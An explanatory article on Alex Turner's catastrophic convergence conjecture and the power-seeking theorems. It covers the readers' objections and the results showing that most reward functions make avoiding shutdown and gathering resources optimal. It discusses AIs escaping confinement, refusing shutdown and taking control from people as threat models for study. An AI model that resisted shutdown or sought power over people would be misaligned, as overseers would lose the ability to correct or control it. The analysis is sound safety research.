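# The catastrophic convergence conjecture: does misaligned AI cause catastrophe mainly by seeking power?

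## What the conjecture says

The catastrophic convergence conjecture is a claim about why a very capable AI with the wrong goal would do enormous harm. Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, proposed it in February 2020: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." For example, an AI that runs a paperclip business might seize a country's power grid because more electricity means more paperclips and controlling the grid makes the AI hard to switch off. Another AI might wreck the grid while carrying out some task and gain nothing from the damage. The blackout would be about as bad for people in either case, but Turner claims that the disasters worth fearing come mostly from AIs that seize control. If he is right, a designer who could keep an AI from gaining power would remove most of the danger without first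 having to specify human values.

### Goals, policies and power

Nearly every word in Turner's sentence has a technical meaning, usually from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system (the agent) learns how to act from numerical rewards. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving a number to each state, or situation, the agent can be in. For example, it might give one point for every paperclip made. A policy specifies an action for every state. An optimal policy earns the most reward possible under a given reward function, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

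The most that an agent could earn from where it now stands is its attainable utility for that goal. For a reward function $R$ and a state $s$, this is

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all policies, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future.

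An agent with a machine that makes one paperclip at every step, forever, gets a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the agent instead spends the first step fetching a second machine, it makes nothing during that step and two paperclips at every step afterwards, for a total of $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 18. Fetching the second machine is better whenever $\gamma$ is above one half. An agent that cares less about the future than that stays at its first machine.

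Attainable utility measures what an agent could do if it tried, whether or not it ever will. In Turner's example, you build a settlement, and he takes it, fortifies it and hires guards to keep you out. He could still farm the land for you or give it back, so his attainable utility is high even for your goals, but he has no particular reason to help you, and your own attainable utility is low.

Turner defines power as the ability to achieve many different goals, or attainable utility averaged over goals. The second generator raises the agent's power because spare electricity is useful for many goals besides making paperclips. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Turner gave the intuition that abilities rise and fall together. If an agent dies, it can do neither of two things, while if it becomes faster, it can probably do both better. An agent seeks power when it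 chooses an action because that action raises its own power, as a means to some other goal. An agent that gains power by luck, or as an unneeded by-product of its plan, has not sought it.

### From physical change to lost abilities

Turner came to this subject through the problem of side effects, which are changes an agent causes in the world that are neither part of its goal nor penalised by it. For example, a robot rewarded only for reaching the far side of a room will break a vase that stands in its path. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, and then one for the lamp, but can never list everything the robot might damage. An impact measure is a penalty on the agent's reward that is meant to discourage large side effects without such a list, whatever the goal.

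Earlier proposals for judging how large an effect is mostly counted physical changes, or tried to keep many states of the world within reach. Physical size is a poor guide, because someone who rearranged a group of stars that no one can ever visit would move an immense amount of matter and harm almost nobody.

Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, asked why some events strike people as a big deal, and concluded that people judge impact by how an event changes their ability to get what they want. In the vocabulary above, impact is change in attainable utility. A traffic jam matters to a commuter who is late and to hardly anyone else. An exploding sun would matter to almost any agent on Earth, whatever its goals, but not to a creature on a distant planet. Impact also depends on expectations. People who had grown up expecting the sun to explode would find it a big deal to learn that it wouldn't,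 while everyone else already expects it to survive.

Turner's own impact measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), follows this idea by penalising an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. In his first experiments, these goals were random reward functions. In one experiment, the agent could push a box irreversibly into a corner or take a slightly longer route to its destination. The penalty was meant to make the agent prefer the longer route, although nobody had told it anything about boxes. It was not obvious why preserving the ability to achieve random goals should protect the things people care about. Turner told AXRP that he had no formal answer in 2019 and wrote his later paper on power to look for one. The conjecture is part of the same inquiry. If harm is a loss of ability, one can ask what an AI would gain by causing a very large loss of that kind.

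### Two senses of catastrophe

Turner calls an event a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants. An event is an objective catastrophe if it does this to agents with very many different goals. For example, before an asteroid strike, humans, AIs and trout can all survive and look at blue things, and the humans and AIs can also build red cubes. After the strike, none of them can do any of these things. The agents need not exist when the event happens. Smashing an empty fish tank, for instance, destroys the ability of fish to live there.

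The first definition is very broad. If an agent values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoelace, then one tied shoelace is a catastrophe for it. Turner thought such cases silly and held that human catastrophes are mostly objective ones. A takeover by a paperclip-making AI falls awkwardly between the two definitions, because it is disastrous for humans and other animals but good for the AI. One reader remarked that an agent could therefore avoid every objective catastrophe and still have reason to take power from humanity. Turner agreed that avoiding objective catastrophes would be the wrong goal to give an AI, and he had introduced the concept only as an aid to thinking.

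Another reader objected to using the same word for the asteroid and for an AI that sets out to torture people, since the asteroid would at least end torture. Turner replied that some catastrophes are worse than others and that "catastrophe" does not mean the worst possible outcome. He agreed that if a malevolent AI were about to escape, releasing a paperclip-maker could be the better choice. A powerful AI is also not a catastrophe merely because it exists, since an AI that helps people get what they want leaves their ability to get it intact.

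So catastrophe here is measured by lost ability, and deaths and destruction count only insofar as they reduce it. Turner set no threshold for "destroys", so a blackout lasting some months might or might not count. Because power and catastrophe are both defined in terms of ability, a catastrophe for humanity means that humanity has lost power, but not necessarily that an AI has gained any. The AI that wrecks the grid for no benefit takes a great deal of power from people and gains none. The definitions don't settle whether AIs would often have reason to do this, which is a factual question.

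### The sentence taken apart

Turner defines "unaligned" broadly. A reward function is aligned if all of its Blackwell-optimal policies do what we want, and unaligned if at least one of them does something we do not want. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal and remains so as the agent gives more and more weight to the future. Fetching the generator qualifies because it is the best plan at every $\gamma$ above one half. A reward function that gives the same reward in every state is unaligned because every policy is optimal under it, including catastrophic ones, even though nothing in the reward favours them.

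Turner's phrase "tend to" allows for exceptions, and he named several. Some unaligned goals cause no catastrophe because doing nothing is their only optimal policy. A reader pointed out that giving such a goal to an asteroid-defence system at the wrong moment could still be a catastrophic act. Other goals are "evil", meaning that they value harming people for its own sake. Their optimal policies are catastrophic, but not because of power-seeking.

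He also limited the conjecture to a single smart AI that pursues reward in the real world, or in another environment of comparable complexity with other agents in it. The best possible player of noughts and crosses is harmless, but that is no evidence against the conjecture, because such a player has no world to take over. He considered structural risk, the harm that arises from many people deploying many such systems, important but out of scope.

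The conjecture concerns optimal policies, an idealisation in which the agent compares everything it could do, and the pressure that makes a catastrophic policy rank highest. A system that causes a disaster by accident has made no such comparison, or has made it badly. Turner's own example of a catastrophe with another origin was an AI that mismanages a power grid and so triggers a nuclear war. He has since added a warning to his original text that it is a misconception to treat a reward function as the specification of a trained system's goal, because reward reshapes the system during training and need not become what the system pursues. Applying a result about optimal policies to trained systems therefore requires a further argument.

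The remaining phrase, "because of", can be checked with the removal test, which is to ask whether the agent would still choose the harmful policy if that policy gave it no extra power. The paperclip AI would leave the grid alone if controlling it brought neither electricity nor protection from being switched off. For the AI that wrecks the grid, the answer depends on why it does so. If it wrecked the grid by mistake, its policy was not optimal and the conjecture does not cover the case. But if the quickest way to finish its task destroys the substations, and its reward function gives no weight to their survival, the AI would wreck the grid without error or malice, even with no power to gain. The damage would be an enormous side effect of its optimal policy. None of the exceptions Turner listed covers this case, and much of the disagreement over the conjecture is about how common it would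 be.

Turner corrected the conjecture's scope after publication. His first version referred to "outer alignment", which concerns whether a reward function would produce the behaviour we want if an AI fully optimised it. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained AI actually pursues that reward. Turner removed the word "outer" and explained that he had meant impact alignment, which concerns whether the AI's actual effects are good or bad for us, as opposed to intent alignment, which concerns what the AI is trying to do. The corrected claim applies whether a bad goal came from a careless designer or from a quirk of training. However, Turner's definition of an aligned reward function still starts from a reward function and its optimal policies. He adapted it from a definition of outer alignment by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replacing "trying to do what we want" with actually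 doing it.

### Three readings

Even with its terms fixed, the sentence supports at least three different claims:

- (a) Most unaligned goals lead to catastrophe, and they do so through power-seeking.
- (b) If a goal is not evil and its optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason.
- (c) The catastrophes that AI really causes, if it causes any, will mostly come about through power-seeking.

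Reading (a) is closest to the conjecture's wording, and it is partly a claim about how many unaligned goals lead to catastrophe. Turner held something like that part in 2021, when he told AXRP that an AI that grades and selects whole outcomes would avoid catastrophe under only a very small set of objectives. Reading (b) could be true even if only one unaligned goal in a thousand led to catastrophe, provided that goal did so through power-seeking. Reading (c) is a forecast, and it depends on matters the other two leave out, such as which goals people actually give to AIs and how far real systems fall short of optimal. Someone could therefore accept (b) and still expect the first major AI disaster to come from a mistake rather than from power-seeking.

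A designer who hopes to prevent catastrophe by discouraging power-seeking needs (b). In a follow-up post, Turner inferred from the conjecture that an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to ruin things for everyone else. A reader objected that this was the fallacy of moving from "if A then B" to "if not A then not B". Turner replied that for non-evil goals the conjecture means that if the optimal policy is catastrophic, "then it's because of power-seeking". Read this way, the conjecture supports the inference, because its contrapositive is that the optimal policy is not catastrophic where power-seeking is not at work.

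Joe Collman, commenting on the original post, accepted that Turner meant this but pointed out that he had written something different. Collman compared Turner's wording to the claim that people teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen. That claim is true, but it doesn't imply that people teleported there with a supply of oxygen would tend to live. Other conditions, such as the near-vacuum, would still kill them, and lack of oxygen is named as the cause only because it is enough by itself. Similarly, power-seeking might be what makes most unaligned goals catastrophic, as (a) says, while another cause would still make them catastrophic if power-seeking were removed. Collman urged Turner to adopt (b) as the official wording. He worried that people would defend the weak form of the conjecture and then unknowingly rely on conclusions that only the strong form supports.

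Allowing exceptions to (b) brings back a version of the same problem. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 unaligned goals are catastrophic, and power-seeking is the reason in 855 of those (95%). That leaves 45 catastrophic goals in which power-seeking plays no part. If only 15 of the 100 harmless goals also involve no power-seeking, then 45 of the 60 goals without it, or three in four, are catastrophic. "Nearly all catastrophic goals work through power" is thus compatible with "most goals that do not work through power are catastrophic", because a statistical tendency, unlike a strict rule, does not imply its contrapositive. How much (b) can reassure a designer depends on how strictly it holds, and the reward function that gives the same reward in every state already shows that it has at least one exception.

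Turner gave the conjecture a credence of 70% in 2020, when he finished the series of posts it belongs to. He listed that figure next to the original wording, so we cannot tell from it how confident he was in (b) specifically. He gave 75% to the claim that agents trained by powerful reinforcement-learning methods on arbitrary reward signals would generally try to take over the world.

In a footnote, he explained the 70% figure by writing that catastrophes seem to divide into those that a goal encourages directly and those that it encourages indirectly, through power-seeking. He added that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher who has also worked on side effects, had contrary intuitions. His division covers the evil AI and the paperclip-maker that seizes the grid, but it doesn't obviously cover an AI that destroys the grid to save a little time because its goal gives the grid no weight.

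## The case for the conjecture

Turner writes online as TurnTrout. In the post that introduced the conjecture, *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* by TurnTrout (2020), he derived it from two sub-claims:

1. As long as humans keep control over the future, their long-term attainable utility stays reasonably high, so no catastrophe has happened.
2. Realistically, an agent has an incentive to take that control only in order to gain power for its own goal.

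The argument is that if humanity has suffered a catastrophe, it must have lost control over the future (sub-claim 1), and if an AI took that control, it did so to gain power (sub-claim 2). Turner was "fairly sure" of sub-claim 2 and used the word "realistically" to allow for evil agents.

### Why an AI would want control

An AI whose goal is to fill the world with paperclips has to change what would otherwise happen, and it can change more if it controls more. The same is true of most other goals, because few of them match the future that would come about anyway. Turner supported this with mathematical results about optimal policies, but the intuition is older and simpler. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Turner's posts for a newsletter, listed plans that would help with many goals, such as earning a lot of money, learning a lot about the world and commanding a perfectly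 loyal army. Shah called the argument from such examples intuitive "but certainly not ironclad".

Turner applied the idea to familiar stories in which an AI escapes from the computer that confines it, refuses to let anyone switch it off, or covers the planet with paperclips. In each story the AI is making itself better able to achieve its goal, and people suffer because they are in its way, not because it hates them.

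Turner also thought that, unless its goals were evil, an AI would have little reason besides gaining power to do people great harm. When a reader of his follow-up post suggested that an AI might kill someone without becoming more powerful, he asked why it would be motivated to, since he thought killing is generally useful to an agent only insofar as it brings power. In the same discussion, he agreed with a suggestion that the danger lies in seeking power and not in having it, because the harm comes when power changes hands. If an agent already has a lot of power and people are doing fine, its continued existence makes little difference to them.

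Turner hoped that the conjecture would also help explain adversarial Goodhart. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. For instance, a factory paid for nails by weight may make a few enormous, useless ones. That is wasteful, but the factory isn't working against its customers. In the adversarial case, which alarms AI safety researchers, an AI with a slightly wrong target ends up working against the people who set it. Competition for power would explain why, since even an AI with a harmless goal could pursue it further with resources that people now hold.

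### Ogre and Giant

Turner used two imaginary agents, Ogre and Giant, to show why agents that seek power come into conflict. Their reward functions are identical, but each agent gets reward for its own power, so they want different things.

Turner began with an easier case, in which two agents are each rewarded for drinking coffee and the supply is limited. They compete because each wants the coffee in its own cup. Their objectives are indexical, meaning that what an objective refers to depends on which agent has it, just as what "my cup" refers to depends on who says it. In Turner's sense, two agents are aligned only if they want to steer towards the same kinds of futures, and the coffee drinkers don't.

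The argument about power is that Ogre and Giant cannot both have as much of it as possible. Ogre's power is its ability to achieve many different goals, and most of those goals need resources. Giant also seeks power, so it guards its own resources and keeps Ogre from using them. Ogre could achieve more if Giant were gone, so it can still gain power by dethroning Giant. If there were ten fields, for example, and an agent's power were the number it controlled, the two could settle on five each, but each would still gain power by taking the other's five.

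Few AIs would have power itself as their goal. Turner held that the reasoning still applies to ordinary goals, because they usually require the same resources. An AI that makes paperclips and an AI that makes staples both need steel, energy and land, so he expected them to come into conflict eventually. Humans need these resources too, which puts them in the same position as the staple-maker. Giving an AI an exact copy of someone's selfish desires would not prevent the conflict, because the AI would then try to get that person's coffee for itself.

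The example shows that an AI can gain by overthrowing a rival, but not that the gain outweighs the losses and risks of a fight. People also compete for land and energy, and they mostly trade, because fighting uses up resources and they might lose. Ogre might also choose to trade if it faced an equal. An optimal policy takes these losses and risks into account, so an AI would seize control only where they were small enough. This is one reason the conjecture is about very capable AI. The less people can resist, the more likely an AI that would gain from taking control is to take it.

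### Why people who keep control can recover

An obvious difficulty for sub-claim 1 is that human values seem fragile. Turner quotes a well-known passage about a mind that has almost all of human morality but lacks boredom, the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. The mind therefore spends the rest of time replaying a single, perfectly chosen experience. If leaving out one value can ruin everything, it seems that an AI could ruin the future for people in countless ways that have nothing to do with power.

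Turner's answer was to separate human values from the human ability to achieve them. It may be very hard to write the values down, and an AI that follows a list with one item missing may produce something dreadful. But people who still have energy, resources, time and competence don't need a list. They can see that the result is bad and make something better. Turner gave several reasons for thinking that this ability is robust:

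- Much of what people care about adds up over space and time, so a bad event in one place doesn't prevent good ones elsewhere.
- People have many sources of value and can lose some without losing all.
- People often care more about what the universe is like than about its exact history.

He contrasted this with an agent for which one loss at Go destroys all possible value. If humans had such a goal, they could discover that one event in the distant past had partly ruined the whole universe for them forever, which he thought unrealistic. He added that such fragility is unusual even among arbitrary goals, because in most of the simplified environments that researchers study mathematically, most reward functions offer several ways to collect reward.

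Kaj Sotala, who commented on the post, suggested that human values might be partly about keeping one's abilities. Psychologists who work on self-determination theory name autonomy, competence and relatedness as basic human needs, and each plausibly helps people get other things they want. Boredom might have a similar origin, since someone who repeats one experience forever learns nothing that would help in an emergency. Turner agreed that evolution probably favoured some values because they are good rules of thumb for staying capable, but he wasn't sure whether this makes the values any simpler.

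Turner concluded from this that most human catastrophes are objective ones. He tested the conclusion on an imagined event that traumatises every human so badly that nobody can pursue anything worthwhile, while trout and AIs carry on as before. The traumatised humans have lost power in general, because they could not build red cubes or reliably keep themselves alive either, even though the event looks like a catastrophe peculiar to humans. Turner took the example to show that human minds are delicate, and did not think it counted against the robustness of human goals.

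If he is right, the two halves of his case fit together. To recover from harm, people need energy, materials, land and time, as they do for nearly everything else. Ogre and Giant fight over these same resources. An AI that competes for them therefore threatens people with the kind of loss that is hardest to repair.

### Three objections from readers

Martín Soto, another commenter, thought it quite realistic that a past event could partly ruin the universe. People regret the Holocaust and still think it worthwhile to improve the future, but Soto argued that the sum of past suffering might be so negative that no achievable future could outweigh it. He thought most people's choices imply something like this view. Suppose, for illustration, that history so far is worth −100 to someone and the best achievable future is worth +60. Attainable utility counts only value from the present onward, so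 it is +60, although the total can be at most −40.

Soto's objection doesn't refute Turner's definition of catastrophe, because the person in the example is still as able as before to get what they want from now on. But it does limit what we can conclude from sub-claim 1. An AI might cause immense suffering and then stop, leaving the survivors with all the resources they had before. Many people would call that the worst event in history, but under Turner's definition it would not be a catastrophe for the survivors.

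Andrew Jacob Sauer suggested that Turner's "catastrophe" really meant humans losing control, which would happen even if a friendly AI took over. Turner replied that a helpful AI leaves people's abilities intact. On that view, keeping control is enough to prevent a catastrophe but isn't strictly necessary, and sub-claim 1 requires only that it be enough.

Charlie Steiner remarked that an agent could dethrone humans without causing an objective catastrophe. His remark shows that the concept of objective catastrophe doesn't quite fit Turner's argument, since the takeover Turner most feared isn't a fully objective catastrophe. Turner's argument requires a slightly different claim, that human catastrophes involve the loss of resources and abilities that are useful for many goals. This is true of both a takeover and an asteroid strike, though in a takeover somebody else ends up with the resources.

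### Earlier and later support

Paul Christiano connected catastrophe with power before Turner did. His *Scalable AI control* defined the problem of AI control as getting AI systems to do what we want to the best of their abilities. He wanted to close the gap between how well AI can serve human values and how well it can serve other values. That gap is hard to measure, because human values may be harder to satisfy than a wish for paperclips. He therefore proposed comparing AIs on convergent instrumental subgoals, intermediate aims such as money or security that help with almost any final goal. He remarked that catastrophic scenarios mostly arise because AI systems fail to pursue these subgoals effectively on our behalf.

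One of Christiano's examples is an AI that plans parties and learns from the user's ratings. If it becomes a better planner than the user can judge, it will produce plans that look good to the user but may not be good. Yet if its own income depended on the party, it would use all of its skill to make the party profitable. In a world with many such systems, people would get worse help than other goals did, and they would gradually lose power without anyone seizing it. Christiano's remark supports Turner's link between human catastrophe and the loss of human power, but it gives less support to the idea that an AI's own pursuit of power is always the cause. He also made the remark in passing, without a separate argument, to explain why progress on the shared subgoals alone would be good news.

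Jessica Taylor's *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors* (2016) turned the remark into an argument about the balance of power. If AIs gain power effectively for humans, humans will keep a large share of the world's power. When someone settles space, the share of its resources that humans can use will roughly match their share of power at that time. The long-run outcome therefore depends on whether anyone can reach those resources at all and on how power is divided between humans and AIs. Taylor expected the division of power to make up most of the alignment problem.

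However, Taylor's argument was conditional on the world escaping damage, such as a severe nuclear winter, that would stop any agent, human or AI, from ever settling space. She considered keeping AI systems from causing such damage another part of the alignment problem, and set it aside in the hope that it would be easier to solve later. Turner quotes two passages as prior work, Christiano's remark and Taylor's argument. Taylor's is the more developed, and in it a disaster that leaves nobody with more power is a separate problem.

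Taylor also pointed out that power isn't a single quantity. Suppose the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and each colour requires its own kind of solar panel. Someone who owns most of the green-absorbing panels will be powerful if the sun turns green and weak if it turns blue. Agents that expect different futures, or care about different ones, will want partly different things. Because their needs overlap less, they will compete less than Ogre and Giant do.

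Shah called the part of Turner's series that contains the conjecture his favourite. He already thought that safety researchers should mainly try to stop an AI from "intentionally" causing a catastrophe, rather than try to guarantee that it never makes an "accidental" mistake, and he liked this part of the series because the conjecture was one way to make that distinction precise. He also saw the conjecture as a crisper version of the idea that convergent instrumental subgoals are in some sense the source of accident risk from AI, so avoiding them would probably solve AI safety.

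Intention and power-seeking don't always go together, though. The AI that wrecks the grid to finish its task sooner foresees the blackout but doesn't aim at it. If everything an AI foresees and accepts counts as intentional, the blackout is one of the failures Shah wanted to prevent, and it is also an intentional catastrophe without power-seeking, which Turner thought would be rare. If only what an AI aims at counts as intentional, neither the conjecture nor Shah's priorities cover the blackout, even though the AI was doing exactly what its goal required.

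### A world in which power-seeking harms nobody

Turner later described a world in which his reasoning about competition doesn't apply. The universe has two halves. You live in the left half, and a very capable AI with a goal that you chose acts in the right half. Once you have chosen the goal, nothing passes between the halves, not even a message. The AI's utility for a whole history $h$ of the universe is the sum of what it gets from each half:

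$$U(h) = U_{\text{left}}(h_{\text{left}}) + U_{\text{right}}(h_{\text{right}})$$

The AI can change only the right-hand term. The other term is constant, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The AI may gather as much power as it likes on its own side, but it has no reason to kill you or to seek power over you. Turner assumed here that the AI ranks actions by what they cause. He noted that an AI with a different decision theory might commit itself to making things worse for humans unless it got its way on their side too, and he set that possibility aside.

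Alignment would still be difficult in such a world. Human values would be as hard to specify as ever, and training might still produce an AI with a different goal from the one you chose. An AI with a proxy objective would make poor use of the right half, so you would lose much of the good that half could have contained, but you would keep everything on your own side.

By describing this world, Turner conceded that an unaligned goal and a strong drive for power are not enough for a catastrophe. The danger also depends on how the world connects the AI to everyone else. He said he sometimes saw arguments that went straight from smart AI and instrumental convergence to disaster, a step he considered usually right in practice but not always valid. The concession does little to weaken the conjecture, because he had limited it from the start to the real world and to similarly complex environments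 with several agents.

The example does not help to decide whether power-seeking or indifference is the greater danger, because the barrier between the halves keeps out both an AI that wants your land and the smoke from an AI that has never thought about you. To separate the two dangers, one could alter the example so that the AI's half contains all the resources it could ever use, but exhaust from its factories leaks into your half. The AI would then gain nothing from your losses, so the Ogre and Giant argument would give no reason to expect trouble, yet you might still suffocate.

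### The missing premise

The leaking factories point to a gap between Turner's sub-claims and his conclusion. Sub-claim 1 implies that a catastrophe involves humans losing control. Sub-claim 2 gives the only realistic motive for taking control. But people can lose control without anyone taking it. Ogre overthrows Giant and takes control, whereas the AI that flattens the substations leaves no one in control.

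Denying that a ruined country has lost control would not close the gap, because it would make sub-claim 1 false. The country's people could still be in charge, with no AI giving orders, and have very low attainable utility. Turner did not define control over the future, but for sub-claim 1 to hold, it has to include the means of shaping the future as well as the right to decide. Anything that destroys those means then destroys control, whatever the motive.

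The argument therefore also needs the premise that agents do not destroy human control as a by-product of something else. This premise is the main point in dispute. Turner's reasons for sub-claim 2 don't establish it, because they concern what an AI would have an incentive to do to people, whereas the AI that wrecks the substations only has to lack a reason to spare them.

A small difference in value can make a destructive route optimal. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 when it finishes laying a cable. The route through the substations takes ten steps and causes a blackout, while the harmless route around them takes eleven. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the destructive route is worth $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$ and the harmless one $0.99^{11} \approx 0.895$, so the optimal policy goes through the substations and gains about one per cent. Taking 0.01 off the total for causing a blackout would make the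 harmless route optimal, but in this example nobody thought to include that penalty.

Power in Turner's sense is the ability to achieve many different goals, and an AI that has laid its cable one step earlier is hardly better placed to pursue most of them. A defender could reply that finishing sooner is still a gain in power because it makes the AI better at achieving its own goal. But every optimal policy does as well as possible by its own goal, so every harmful optimal policy would then count as power-seeking, and the conjecture would be true by definition.

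A better defence draws on Turner's point about recovery. Destroying humanity's long-term prospects takes far more than one blackout, because people repair substations and switch off machines that keep wrecking them. To do lasting damage, an AI would usually have to overcome people's efforts to stop it, and for that it would need power over them. The physical harm would then be a by-product, but by the removal test, the catastrophe would still depend on power-seeking, because an AI that gained no power to resist would be stopped before the damage became catastrophic.

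This defence covers harms that are slow, visible and reversible, but not harm that is complete before anyone notices or that people cannot undo. It also does not help when people depend so heavily on the AI's work that they hesitate to switch it off. How often an unaligned goal would cause harm that this defence does not cover depends on the goal and on how much the AI's work would interfere with things people need. Researchers who reject the conjecture think it would happen often.

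## What the power-seeking theorems prove, and the doubts about them

Ogre and Giant make it plausible that agents with different goals would compete for the same resources, but two imaginary agents can't show what most goals have in common. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power mathematically and proves more generally that, in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Later papers extended the result to imperfect agents and to agents that learn a goal in training. The critics discussed below dispute what the mathematics implies about the AIs people will actually build and about harm to anyone else, not the mathematics itself.

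### A formula for power

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. Such a process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward function, a discount rate $\gamma$, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. That probability depends only on the agent's current state and action. Turner and colleagues asked how optimal behaviour changes as the reward function varies.

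They define the POWER of a state as

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the agent's present state, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, which represents the range of goals under consideration. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}$ means the average over reward functions $R$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the agent's attainable utility for $R$. Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$, the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there and can't change that. The weights on later steps, $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The fraction in front is the inverse of this sum, so it turns the total into an average reward per step, which stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

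In a simple example, a robot at a junction can turn left and switch off for good, or turn right into a hall with three workshops, where it chooses one and stays forever. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly at random from the numbers between 0 and 1. The off state has its own reward because some goals might favour being off.

The average of a single draw is 1/2, so the robot's POWER is 1/2 once it is off. From the hall it can pick the best of three workshops, and the largest of three draws averages 3/4, so its POWER there is 3/4. Now suppose the robot is so far-sighted that only its final location matters. Each of its four possible final locations is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of them lie to the right, so turning right is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions.

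The hall's POWER and the share of reward functions for which turning right is optimal are both 3/4, but they measure different things. If there were two final locations on the left, the robot's POWER there would be 2/3 and its POWER in the hall would still be 3/4, while turning right would be optimal for 3/5 of reward functions. The share also depends on how patient the robot is. If it cared only about the next step, it would compare the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the hall, and turning right would be optimal for half of reward functions.

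Turner and colleagues call one action power-seeking relative to another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. This definition doesn't depend on why the agent takes the action. Suppose the robot's reward function favours the middle workshop. The robot turns right to reach it, and would still turn right if someone bricked up the other two. By the removal test, the other two play no part in its choice, but the formal definition still counts the turn as power-seeking. The 3/4 figure describes the whole collection of goals, more of which have their best location on the right. The conjecture also requires that an individual agent gain power as a means to its goal.

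### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends on the choice of $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only the goal of being switched off, the off state has the most POWER. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man that ends when the player dies, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Suppose the rewards for these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0. The rewards can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in four, so twice as many of these reward functions favour staying alive as favour dying. The same count holds for any three different rewards, and this is the sense in which "most" reward functions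 favour survival.

The theorems' symmetry condition is that the futures open to the agent after one action contain a copy of those open to it after the other. The copy is made by swapping states in pairs. In the robot example, swapping "off" with "first workshop" turns the only final location on the left into one of the three on the right. So every reward function that makes the left turn optimal can be turned into one that makes the right turn optimal by exchanging the rewards of those two states. Different left-favouring functions produce different right-favouring ones, so the right-favouring functions are at least as numerous. They are in the majority if the right also offers something extra that could be worth having.

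How closely the copy must match depends on whether the agent discounts future rewards. If the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, only the places or cycles of places where it can end up have to match. If it discounts future rewards, the futures have to match step by step, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is hard to satisfy. They expect the looser condition to hold in many environments that researchers use, because these tend to be regular. For example, an environment with three similar rooms has three similar sets of places where the agent can end up.

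The theorems apply mainly to shutdown. An agent that is shut down for good is usually stuck in a single state. If there are at least two other states where it could remain indefinitely, then under most reward functions, avoiding shutdown is optimal for a sufficiently patient agent. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches one "game over" screen, while one who walks away can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes.

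The result isn't true by definition. Turner and colleagues give an example in which gaining power is a detour. One action leads to a state from which the agent can reach any of three places (POWER 3/4), while another gives it a more direct route to only two of them (POWER 2/3). The second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because an agent that already knows which place it wants doesn't need the option of going elsewhere.

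### From perfect agents to trained ones

POWER counts what an agent could do with an optimal policy, even if the agent doesn't know that policy. You could buy the winning ticket in tonight's lottery, but we wouldn't normally say you have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a second version, based on the best policy the agent knows. Suppose there are five places to end up, the agent knows how to reach three, and rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent's POWER by this version is 3/4, and it rises to 5/6 once the agent learns how to reach the other two.

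Turner and Tadepalli replaced the theorem's assumption of optimality with retargetability, meaning that people can redirect an agent's choices by changing an input, such as its reward function. If every input that leads the agent to one set of outcomes can be rearranged into $n$ inputs that lead it to another set, and no two original inputs share a rearranged one, then at least $n$ times as many inputs lead to the second set as to the first.

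One of Turner and Tadepalli's test cases is Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game about collecting treasure in a temple full of traps. The player has five possible first actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. For an agent that takes the best-rewarded first action, at least four times as many reward functions give the highest reward to one of the other four actions as to the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli proved the same ratio for a simple learning algorithm that tries actions and estimates their rewards. They also considered an agent that maximises the reward for whatever is on the screen at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions lead this agent to leave the room.

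Even an agent that picks a final screen at random satisfies the theorem, so the result depends on the numbers of outcomes, not on the agent having a motive. An agent that always climbs down the ladder, whatever its input, does not satisfy it. Neither does DQN, an early learning algorithm that explores too poorly to leave the first room under any reward function. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better algorithms are more retargetable, because much of what makes an algorithm impressive is being able to direct an agent towards many different outcomes. They thought agents in 2022 were not dangerous because they could not yet learn the complicated plans needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

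Turner's warning that a trained system need not pursue reward also applies to these theorems. He argued for this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which Turner and Tadepalli summarise in a footnote. An AI that earns reward for every paperclip might come to care about paperclips, full boxes, or following the factory manager's instructions, since each of these would have earned reward in training. A theorem about most reward functions therefore applies to trained systems only if different rewards reliably produce different goals. Turner and Tadepalli thought this likely, by analogy with how changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities, but they labelled it speculation.

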